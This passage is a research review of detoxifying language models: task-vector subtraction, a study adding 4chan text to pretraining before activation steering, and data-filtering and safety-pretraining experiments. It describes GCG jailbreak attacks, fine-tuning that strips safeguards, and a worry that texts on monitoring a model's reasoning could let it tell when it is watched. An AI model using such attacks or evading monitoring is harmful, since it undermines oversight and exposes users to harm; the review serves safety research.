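Like an anti-expert, a toxic copy also learns how people write comments, so its task vector may overlap with weights that the model uses for ordinary language. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, found that subtracting a whole toxic vector lowered performance on general knowledge and reasoning. They compared the toxic vector with task vectors for other tasks to find the directions they share. With two vectors, they counted directions as shared if they were within about 23 degrees of each other. Subtracting only the part unique to the toxic vector cut toxicity on ToxiGen by 47% and preserved performance on general-knowledge tests. The shared part depends on which other task vectors the developer includes, so the method doesn't protect abilities that none of them use.

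*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves, for a simplified transformer that sorts inputs into two classes, that subtraction works when the task to remove is unrelated to the task to keep, or contradicts it. This gives a similar reason for caution about subtracting toxic weights, because toxic and ordinary writing share grammar and most of their vocabulary, and so fit neither description well.

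Another approach is to train cleaner vectors. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds a penalty during fine-tuning that makes the vectors for different tasks more nearly perpendicular. In one image model, this lowered accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten by a further 10 percentage points. It is unknown whether the penalty would work as well for toxicity in a language model.

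Developers have also used weight subtraction to reduce false statements, social bias and hallucination, according to *Task Vector Bases* (2025). Lu and colleagues point out that each model with a different architecture needs its own toxic copy and its own value of $\lambda$. An anti-expert can steer any model with the same vocabulary, but a task vector from GPT-2 cannot be added to the weights of a Llama model.

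A version closer to the full DExperts method fine-tunes two copies of a model in opposite directions and uses the difference between their weights, so that whatever both copies learned cancels out. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) tested this on refusal instead of toxicity, comparing it with an edit restricted to the parts of the network most involved in refusing. When both methods made models refuse harmful requests equally often, the unrestricted edit almost always made them refuse more harmless requests.

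## An experiment that varied toxic text in pretraining and then detoxified the models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models that differ in much more than the toxic text in their training data. RoBERTa was trained on more data of every kind than BERT, and T5 was larger than GPT-2. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues trained a series of models that differ mainly in their share of toxic training text, then tried to detoxify them. Three of the four authors had worked on inference-time intervention (ITI), the steering method they relied on most.

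The experiment started from the finding by Lee and colleagues that preference training leaves GPT-2's toxic vectors in place. The researchers who ran it reasoned that if later training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, it might be better to strengthen that knowledge in pretraining, so that the model represents toxicity clearly enough for developers to suppress it.

### From 0% to 25% text from 4chan

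The models follow the design of Olmo-1B, a fully open language model. Li and colleagues trained all of them on the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added 4chan forum text in steps of 5%, from 0% to 25%. They trained two models with different random seeds at each of the six levels. Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, adding toxic text did not reduce the amount of harmless text, but it increased the total from 20.1 billion tokens for the clean model to as many as 25.7 billion.

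The 4chan text comes from an archive that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues collected for *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). The archive holds 134.5 million posts from the forum's "Politically Incorrect" board, dated June 2016 to November 2019. Li and colleagues describe 4chan as almost completely toxic, but only 37% of the posts in the archive have a Perspective API toxicity score above 0.5. Many of the others discuss elections and news.

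A corpus with "10% toxic data" therefore contains much less than 10% toxic text. If 0.6% of C4 is toxic, as Welbl and colleagues found, the share in the mixture is about 4%, close to the 4.3% that Gehman and colleagues estimated for GPT-2's training documents. The comparison is rough, because the API changed between these measurements and a forum post is much shorter than a web page. Still, the 10% model may have been trained on about the same proportion of toxic text as an ordinary model trained on unfiltered web pages.

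### Overlapping concepts in a toy model

A language model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some concepts' directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept, $E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$, where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it is parallel to one of them. To see how entanglement depends on training data, they trained tiny transformers with four-dimensional activations on sequences from three artificial generators, which together produced 12 patterns. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the greatest overlap must be at least 0.43, and the patterns in the trained models typically had an entanglement of about 0.8. When one generator supplied less data than the others, its patterns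 were more entangled, and their entanglement fell sharply towards the average as its share grew. Toxicity in C4 would be like the patterns from the undersupplied generator.

### Probes for toxicity in the Olmo models

Li and colleagues tested how well probes could detect toxicity from the Olmo models' activations. They ran 8,960 human-rated ToxiGen sentences through the clean model and the model trained with 25% 4chan text, and trained a probe on the output of each attention head. They did not calculate entanglement for these models, which would have required a list of the concepts the models represent.

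On held-out sentences, the average head was about one percentage point more accurate in the 4chan model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18. The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which may matter more than the average because ITI changes only the most accurate heads. The interval seems to reflect variation among heads, not training runs, so it doesn't measure how much another pair of models would differ.

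A more accurate probe doesn't prove that toxicity is less entangled with other features, because a direction can separate toxic from harmless text very well and still overlap with the direction for slang. The claim that toxicity is less entangled in the Olmo models is therefore an inference from the toy model, supported by the steering results but not by a measurement of entanglement.

They also looked up the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, this time using probes trained on Jigsaw's comments. By their count, about 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the 4chan model. That difference could easily be chance, and many of the tokens are fragments of words. Both lists contain group names, such as "Gay" for the clean model and "Jews" for the 4chan model, so the directions may partly reflect whom toxic comments are about.

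In another test, similar to self-diagnosis, Li and colleagues showed each model four worked examples and then asked whether a ToxiGen sentence was toxic. The models got better at this as the share of 4chan text in their pretraining data rose, which is consistent with an earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues. So a model pretrained on clean text is likely to be worse at self-diagnosis, though the test doesn't separate recognising toxicity from answering a question about it.

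The 4chan text had little effect on general ability. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, accuracy on the MMLU benchmark was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Average accuracy on eight other benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%.

### What prompting and steering achieved

For the detoxification tests, Li and colleagues sampled 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. They scored the models' continuations with the Perspective API and reported toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. To check for damage, they measured the models' average prediction loss on OpenWebText. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the clean model's loss of 2.60 corresponds to a perplexity of about 13.5.

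ITI changed 30 attention heads at a strength ($\alpha$) of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong). The prompting method put an instruction before the text, beginning "Ensure all outputs are respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. "RTP" stands for RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
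|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without detoxification, the 10% model was more toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction made almost no difference to the clean model but cut the 10% model's score by 46%, which left it less toxic than the clean model.

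On ToxiGen, however, the instruction helped both models, cutting the clean model's score by 22% and the 10% model's by 41%. Li and colleagues don't explain why the results differ between the two sets of prompts. It may be because the instruction also covers promoting inclusivity and avoiding stereotypes, which suits ToxiGen's prompts about minority groups. C4 has plenty of respectful writing on such subjects, and Mendu and colleagues found that 2.8% of its pages discuss hate or violence without promoting it. A clean model could learn from those pages how to write carefully about minorities and still not know how to avoid ordinary abuse.

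None of these models had been trained to follow instructions, so the instruction could only affect the output as context, as any opening sentence would. The prompting result is the closest this experiment comes to self-debiasing. But self-debiasing prompts for toxic text, while this experiment prompted for polite text, and a model might respond to only one kind of prompt.

Weak steering lowered the 10% model's score more than the clean model's, and the difference was larger on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts. On ToxiGen, the clean model's score fell from 41.40 to 36.30 and the 10% model's from 49.50 to 16.25. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model's score fell from 31.15 to 24.83 and the 10% model's from 46.08 to 20.09.

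### Comparing the models at the same loss

Steering at the same high strength raised the clean model's loss by 0.28, equivalent to a 32% rise in perplexity, and the 10% model's loss by 0.61, an 84% rise. This seems to contradict the entanglement argument, since steering along the 10% model's cleaner direction should do less damage. But ITI scales each push by how much a head's output normally varies along the direction. If the 10% model's outputs vary more with toxicity, which seems likely, the same $\alpha$ pushes them further.

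It is fairer to compare the models' toxicity after steering has brought them to the same loss. In the next table, the 10% model's figures are Li and colleagues' results for weak and medium steering. The clean model's figures are straight-line estimates between the settings they tested.

| Loss after steering | Clean: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | 10% 4chan: RTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
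| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.9 | 20.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

On ToxiGen, the 10% model still has less than half the clean model's toxicity at either loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, it scores about four points lower than the clean model with light steering, but almost the same with heavier steering. The latter comparison doesn't depend on estimates, because the clean model scored 13.33 at a loss of 2.88 under strong steering, and the 10% model scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 under medium steering. The 10% model can reach lower scores than the clean model did, but only at a loss of 3.23, well above any in the clean model's results.

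The paper's title also obscures how well steering worked on the clean model. ITI was less efficient there, but strong steering still cut the model's ToxiGen score by 52% and its RealToxicityPrompts score by 57%. If the clean model had no usable representation of toxicity, steering along the probes' directions should have done about as little as steering along a random direction did in the truthfulness experiment.

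### How much toxic text the clean model had read

The most likely reason is that C4 supplied enough toxic text. Li and colleagues call C4 "completely clean" at one point and "almost" non-toxic at another. If 0.6% of it is toxic, the clean model's 20 billion tokens would include about 120 million toxic tokens. That is nearly 3,000 times the 40,960 tokens in the smallest set that Liu and colleagues used to train an anti-expert for DExperts. The 10% model would have been trained on roughly 900 million toxic tokens, seven to eight times as many as the clean one.

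Other counts also find toxic text in C4, but the amount varies enormously with the method. In *What's In My Big Data?*, a list of toxic terms flagged only 0.01% of C4's documents, while a classifier that counted a document as toxic if any one of its sentences was flagged 5.75%. The list matched 47 uses of offensive words unrelated to minorities but 158,000 uses of words that are offensive about minorities, so Google's filter had let many of the latter through. C4 even contains text from 4chan and the white-supremacist site Stormfront, according to Gizmodo.

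The experiment compares models pretrained on a little toxic text with models pretrained on much more. None of them was pretrained on close to zero toxic text, so the results can't be used to find the amount below which the steering method would stop working.

### More 4chan text, and other kinds of training

On ToxiGen, toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%. Beyond that it began to rise again, but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues regard 10% as specific to their models and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment. They chose the 10% model for the main comparison because it had the lowest ToxiGen toxicity after steering, so its ToxiGen scores may be slightly too favorable.

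The toy model doesn't predict this reversal, because its entanglement fell towards the average and stayed low. The trained models' ability to classify toxic text also kept improving beyond 10% toxic data, so better recognition alone can't explain how well steering works. A simpler explanation is that toxicity without steering kept rising as toxic data increased up to 20%, which left more for the same steering to remove.

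Li and colleagues checked whether the benefit extended to two common forms of later training, neither designed specifically for toxicity. One was supervised fine-tuning on example answers from general collections of instructions, web questions and code. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO) with UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferred and rejected answers.

| 4chan text | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RTP | Fine-tuning: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RTP | DPO: loss |
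|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

The models pretrained with 4chan text started out much more toxic than the clean model. After supervised fine-tuning, they were less toxic than the clean model, but only by one or two points, and their loss was slightly higher.

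DPO barely changed the clean model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, from 31.15 to 29.67, but lowered the 10% model's score from 46.08 to 13.02 at nearly the same loss. This is better evidence than the steering results that toxic pretraining text helps with openly abusive prompts, because the advantage doesn't disappear at equal loss. DPO on the 10% model also beat medium steering on these prompts, with a lower loss (2.73 versus 2.85), but steering was much better on ToxiGen.

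A clean model that hardly distinguishes rude answers from polite ones might learn little about rudeness from these pairs. That would fit the result, but Li and colleagues didn't test it. The work on GPT-2 also suggests a risk with the 10% model. If DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place here too, anyone who can change the model's weights might restore its original toxicity, which was higher than the clean model's.

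Two other methods in the comparison labelled the pretraining text instead of adding 4chan posts to it. INST, which Prabhumoye and colleagues developed in 2023, starts each text with a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. The developer later starts every prompt with the sentence for non-toxic text. This makes the base model class-conditional, like the guide in GeDi. INST scored 18.99 on ToxiGen at a loss of 2.73, while steering the clean model to the same loss would have given a score of about 28. But INST scored 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, hardly better than no detoxification. MEDA, which adds each text's numerical toxicity score to the training data, scored 22.02 on ToxiGen and 28.32 on RealToxicityPrompts.

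If these models were trained only on C4, as the paper's description implies, labels can elicit more of what a model learns about ToxiGen's subject matter from a filtered corpus than ITI can. The clean model's weak results under steering would then be partly due to limits of the steering method.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic pretraining text made the models harder to attack. They used GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when the string is added to the request. They ran GCG on 200 requests from the AdvBench collection.

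| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan | 82% | 38.5% |

Strong steering clearly helped both models. The difference between them after steering was 92 successful attacks against 77, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two models were equally vulnerable. (A comparison prompt by prompt might be more sensitive, but the paper gives only the totals.)

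Strong steering also damaged the 10% model's predictions far more than the clean model's. A model that predicts ordinary text badly may fail to write a working answer to a harmful request even if it doesn't resist the request. A comparison at equal loss would have been more informative here too.

### What else differed between the models

Adding 4chan text increased the total amount of training data and changed its style and subject matter as well as its toxicity. Forum posts are short, informal and argumentative, and the board's users write a great deal about politics. Any of these differences could affect how a model represents rude language. Li and colleagues controlled for the total number of tokens in one of their MMLU tests, but report no such control for detoxification.

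Removing toxic text also leaves a model with less text to train on, which could itself change the model's behavior. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) controlled for this. It removed the toxic or hateful sentences, 3.39% of the total, from a small pretraining corpus, which reduced the models' social bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so having less text does not alone explain the fall in bias. The study did not test whether the models became harder to detoxify.

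The equivalent control for the Olmo experiment would add harmless 4chan posts to C4 in the same quantities. It would be easy to build, because Papasavva and colleagues published a toxicity score with every post that contains text. If models trained on those posts were as easy to steer as the 10% model, the toxicity of the added posts would not explain why that model is easy to steer.

Some of the 10% model's advantage on ToxiGen, which focuses on minority groups, could come from training on more text about those groups, whether toxic or not. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list removed a disproportionate amount of text about minorities, so the clean model's training data was missing harmless writing about them as well as abuse. In the 4chan archive, 12.5% of posts name a nationality or a religious or political group.

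The steering directions may also work better on ToxiGen. Li and colleagues trained their head probes on ToxiGen sentences and appear to have used the same probes for ITI, in which case steering would be most precise on text resembling those sentences. This might explain why the 10% model's lead over the clean model was much larger on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts, where the lead vanished at higher loss.

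All the toxicity scores come from the Perspective API, with no human ratings. Since the API misses a lot of subtle hostility, a steered model that only stopped using open insults could score as less toxic than it was. The loss on OpenWebText also doesn't measure whether the steered models' own writing remained fluent and varied.

The models are small and were trained briefly, on roughly 20 tokens per parameter if they have a billion parameters. Their size is uncertain because the paper describes 24 layers with activations 1,024 numbers wide, and a standard transformer of that shape has about half a billion parameters or fewer. Training a larger model on more of C4 would expose it to more toxic text, even at the same low rate, and give it more room to represent rare concepts separately. Either change could narrow the gap between a clean model and an unfiltered one.

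Li and colleagues tested prompting, activation steering and later training on these models, but not GeDi, DExperts or self-debiasing. Their results therefore don't show how the same change in pretraining would affect the methods that compare word probabilities.

### Later studies

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Olmo experiment as of early December 2026, but several later papers discuss it, and two of them limit how widely its conclusion applies.

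*Deep Ignorance* proposes an explanation for why filtering works so much better against knowledge of biological weapons than against toxicity. It suggests that training on harmful text helps control only what it calls propensities, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. Scientific facts do, and a model learns them from a small number of documents and can't easily reconstruct them if those are missing. On this view, bad data may make toxicity easier to control, but this is no reason to keep instructions for making weapons in the corpus. The hypothesis fits the existing results, but no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of text under the same conditions.

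The closest later experiment concerns medicine. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. When they hid individual medical tokens, the model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. When they removed whole documents instead, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

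The result for hidden tokens appears to contradict Li and colleagues, because the model controlled its behaviour better after training on less of the relevant text, but Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks differ. A model can refuse medical questions just by detecting words it has rarely or never seen, which doesn't work for toxicity because toxic text consists mostly of familiar words. Their probe results fit this explanation. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, two subjects within the filtered material.

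For toxicity, this suggests that a heavily filtered model might detect unusual text but fail to distinguish insults from jokes or quotations. C4's filter worked on whole pages, so the better result for hidden tokens is weak evidence about the models Li and colleagues trained.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found support for their general view in experiments that varied how pretraining text discusses AI systems. It agrees that examples of bad behaviour can help a model represent what it should avoid. But it still considers filtering useful in some cases, such as removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because these accounts could help the model work out when someone is watching.

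## Other evidence from models trained on filtered text

The Olmo-1B models are small, and even the cleanest was trained on a fair amount of toxic text. Other groups have filtered more strictly, trained larger models or removed a different kind of content. Some tested whether a model could recognise toxic text, some measured how often it generated such text, and some tested whether it refused harmful requests. A model trained on filtered text can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

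### Toxic writing falls much more than recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the training text at a time. To vary toxicity, they scored C4's documents with the Perspective API and removed those above a cut-off, which ranged from 0.95 to 0.3. They also tried filtering with Google's word list, since their starting version of C4 had not been filtered with it, and tried an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

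To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and tested it on held-out ones. These came from ToxiGen, Social Bias Frames and two rounds of DynaHate, a collection of sentences that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers. To measure toxic writing, they had the models continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and prompts about gender, race and religion. The last two columns of the table give the average change relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

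| Filter on C4 | Text kept | ToxiGen score | DynaHate score, round 4 | Recognition | Toxic writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic text removed | 92.2% | 91.4 | 85.7 | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 91.1 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.9 removed | 94.9% | 90.6 | 83.9 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | 90.5 | 82.8 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | 90.5 | 81.9 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
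| Above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 90.2 | 75.6 | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Word list | 78.6% | 90.7 | 81.8 | −1.8% | −25.6% |

The strictest filter halved toxic writing and lowered toxicity recognition by only about 5%. Almost all of that drop came from DynaHate, whose sentences were designed to be difficult. On ToxiGen, the most heavily filtered model scored less than one point below the unfiltered one, so it could still learn to recognise most hostility about minorities.

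Small differences in the table mean little. Longpre and colleagues scored unfiltered C4 in two separate series of experiments, and the results differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test. The drop of nearly nine points on DynaHate is much larger. The overall pattern also held when they filtered the Pile, a collection of books, papers, code and web pages. The strictest filter on the Pile lowered toxic writing by 31% and recognition of it by 2.7%.

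Having less training text doesn't seem to explain the fall in recognition, although losing text of any kind might make a model worse at every task. A filter that removed low-quality pages kept only 46% of C4, and recognition rose by 1.8%. Removing all the computer code from the Pile, which made up 19% of the text, left recognition practically unchanged.

Much of the loss in recognition came from lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3, which increased the loss from 1.8% to 5.2%. Text in that range falls below the usual threshold for calling something toxic, so models may learn some of what they need for difficult cases from mildly hostile text, or from text about hostility, rather than from plain abuse. The cut-offs are not comparable with those in other studies. A cut-off of 0.5 removed 24% of the text here, while Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4's documents scored that high.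 The missing word list explains part of the gap, and the two groups may have scored long documents differently.

Books could be one such source. In the Pile, they had the most profane and toxic text of any domain and ranked among the highest in quality. Removing books, which made up 7% of the text, lowered recognition by 1.3%. Removing every document that scored above 0.7 took out more text but lowered recognition less, by 1.0%. Novels often include the reaction to an insult, which might help a model learn what the insult means. However, the 0.3% difference could easily be chance.

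Longpre and colleagues advise developers to preserve a model's ability to recognize toxic language during pretraining and to reduce its toxic output afterwards, with methods such as PPLM. That advice assumes the later methods work, and many of them depend on the knowledge of toxic language that filtering reduces.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

A developer can also remove harmful text but keep its subject matter. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, mainly on educational web pages, code and mathematics. Their classifiers scored each web passage for harm from 0 to 5. Harm included fraud, hacking and disinformation as well as harassment and discrimination, so the study covers much more than toxicity.

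The researchers had a Llama model rewrite the passages that scored 1 to 3 so that the new text explained the harm. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were. They turned the worst passages, which scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into short educational articles about why such requests are wrong.

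After pretraining, the researchers taught every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. All the models then refused almost all harmful requests. Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which tends to make models refuse less often even though the problems are harmless, and counted how many harmful requests the models complied with.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
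|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only passages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone left the model slightly less safe than no filtering. Maini and colleagues say this is because the model had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. This explanation is a little too strong, since the instruction training included plenty of harmful requests and the filtered model did learn to refuse them, though its refusals didn't last. The difference between the two models was also modest, at five percentage points.

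The step from 43.8% to 33.6% is more informative. The rewritten passages restored information about harmful subjects with hardly any of the original harmful wording, and the resulting model was safer than the unfiltered one. A model can apparently learn something useful about harm from text that discusses it, which is consistent with the possibility that milder text contributed to the C4 results. The last two steps are weaker evidence about the role of knowledge, because refusal dialogues and moral lessons also teach the desired behaviour directly.

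The safest of their models did train on harmful passages, but with a special marker meaning "potentially unsafe" inserted at random, at about one in twenty positions. The model learned to predict the marker like any other token. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the most fluent of the rest.

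With the markers and SafeBeam, the share of successful requests fell from 20.0% to 8.4%. SafeBeam relies on the base model's knowledge because it uses no outside classifier at generation time, so it can avoid only what the model learned to associate with the marker.

### A model that read only safe text

Five of the same researchers then studied when in pretraining to introduce this material. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model's data included the rewritten passages, refusals and other safety material from the beginning. The other three started on safe text only. Two of them received the safety material after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and the third stayed on safe text throughout.

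They tested the base models by giving them the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. Under ordinary sampling, which draws each token from the ten most likely, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The safest models were those that began training on the safety material 20% or 60% of the way through. The results were similar after instruction training.

The experiment doesn't isolate exposure to harmful text, so it isn't direct evidence that a model has to know about harm to avoid it. The safe-only model was trained without the descriptions of harm, but also without any of the refusal dialogues or moral lessons. It could have been less safe because it didn't recognise harmful text, or because it had no practice in rejecting it. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that their models were trained on different amounts of safety material, but point out that more of it did not consistently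 make a model safer. This suggests that quantity isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of practice. The rewriting step in the earlier study comes closer to separating them, because it added descriptions of harm before any refusals.

The safe-only model also did worse on general factual knowledge, scoring 6.0% on TriviaQA compared with 12.7% for the model that had the safety material from the start. Their averages across seven benchmarks differed by only about one point.

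Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of each model's last layer to tell safe web passages from harmful ones. The probes worked better the earlier a model had started training on the safety material. The improvement was slight when the material consisted only of rewritten passages and refusals, and clearer when it included the unsafe markers. So most of the gain seems to come from labelled harmful text, which gives a model more than exposure alone.

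The model with the best-separated activations was the safest when SafeBeam guided the sampling, but not under ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling has no step that uses the distinction between safe and harmful text, so a model can represent the distinction well and still complete a harmful passage. SafeBeam does use the distinction, and it benefited most from early exposure. Li and colleagues proposed the same dependence on a model's own knowledge for activation steering, and this result finds it with a different method and a broader definition of harm.

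The results were less clear in a test with GCG, the jailbreak search that Li and colleagues also used. With SafeBeam, the models that were first given safety material after 20% or 60% of training resisted these attacks much better than the safe-only model or the model given safety material from the start. With ordinary sampling, the timing made no noticeable difference.

### Medicine: better refusals after less reading

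Experiments on medical text are the best evidence that a model doesn't need to know a subject to be steered away from it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared three kinds of filtering. The first removed whole documents about medicine. Loss masking left medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. Removal replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never read it.

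The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. One of the filtered models attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and peer pressure. With removal, the filtered model's loss on medical text was as poor as that of an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With filtering of whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

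Rathi and Radford then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer health questions with a one-sentence refusal and to answer other requests normally. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions.

| Filtering | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of medical tokens | About twice the unfiltered rate | No notable increase |
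| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered rate | No notable increase |
| Removal of whole documents | Only slightly above its rate for other requests | Almost as frequent as for health questions |

In a second version, the models had to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence. The model trained on text with tokens removed again refused health questions much more often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on text with whole documents removed did somewhat better than before and refused few ordinary requests.

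These results challenge the idea that bad data makes good models. The model with the least medical knowledge was the easiest to control on medical topics. The filtered models were slightly worse at detecting medical text, but the gap shrank as the models grew. Weaker recognition of filtered content might therefore be limited to small models, which nearly all the toxicity studies have used.

A further challenge is that crude filtering, rather than a lack of toxic text, may have caused the clean models' problems in two of these studies. Longpre and colleagues' filters removed whole documents, and Maini and colleagues' removed whole passages, which discards a lot of useful context along with the abuse. In the medical experiment, removing whole documents also made refusals generalise worst of the options tested. A filter that hid only the abusive words might produce a model that is both clean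 and easy to control. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering for vaguer traits of a model's character.

Their explanation for the refusals, though, is that the model only had to react to unfamiliar words, a shortcut that mostly isn't available for toxic text. The result for loss masking supports this explanation. Models trained with masking were also bad at medicine, but they had seen medical words many times as context, and they refused health questions no more often than the unfiltered model. If ignorance of medicine made refusal easy, masking should have increased refusals too, although it left models with somewhat more medical knowledge than removal did.

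Toxic text generally uses familiar words, but slurs may be an exception. Some seldom appear outside abuse, so a thorough filter could make them as unfamiliar to a model as a medical term. The medical result is therefore more likely to carry over to slurs than to other toxic text. A model trained on filtered text might learn to avoid a slur missing from its training data by avoiding unfamiliar words in general, though it would probably avoid harmless rare words too.

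### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sets of results. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using a list of technical terms to filter out text related to biological weapons. The strongest version of the filter removed about 8% of the documents. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 scientific papers. The filtered models remained resistant after 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid safeguards added to other models after pretraining.

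They hypothesize that filtering gives lasting protection against precise knowledge but not against general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tested this on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one of them pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They fine-tuned the models for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. When the prompt contained several examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model was substantially more likely than the unfiltered one to comply with the next request.

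The biology models gave a very different result, but the two experiments differed in more than the kind of content. The biology models were four times as large, and their filter could rely on technical vocabulary. The attacks also had different aims, and teaching a model thousands of facts about viruses is a bigger task than teaching it to comply with requests. O'Brien and colleagues caution against assuming that results from models this small will hold for the largest ones.

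Some of the other studies fit the distinction between tendencies and precise knowledge well. Filtering alone didn't reduce the tendency to comply in Maini and colleagues' experiment, while token filtering was very effective at removing medical knowledge.

The results on C4 support the hypothesis less clearly. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, the strictest filter lowered the rate of toxic continuations after harmless prompts from 41.8% to 19.8%, a cut of 53%, so filtering does affect tendencies. But the hypothesis is about how long the effect lasts when someone works against it. A toxic prompt works against it to some extent, and after toxic prompts the filter lowered the rate only from 84.6% to 55.0%, a cut of 35%, so the filtered model still tended to continue in the prompt's tone.

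Toxicity also involves knowledge as well as tendency. Recognising a coded phrase or an obscure slur takes specific information that being rude does not, and a model may have only a few documents to learn it from. The drop on DynaHate, with almost no drop on ToxiGen, would make sense if filtering removed some of these details but left the general idea of hostility intact. That reading is speculative, because the DynaHate sentences could be hard for other reasons, such as irony or negation.

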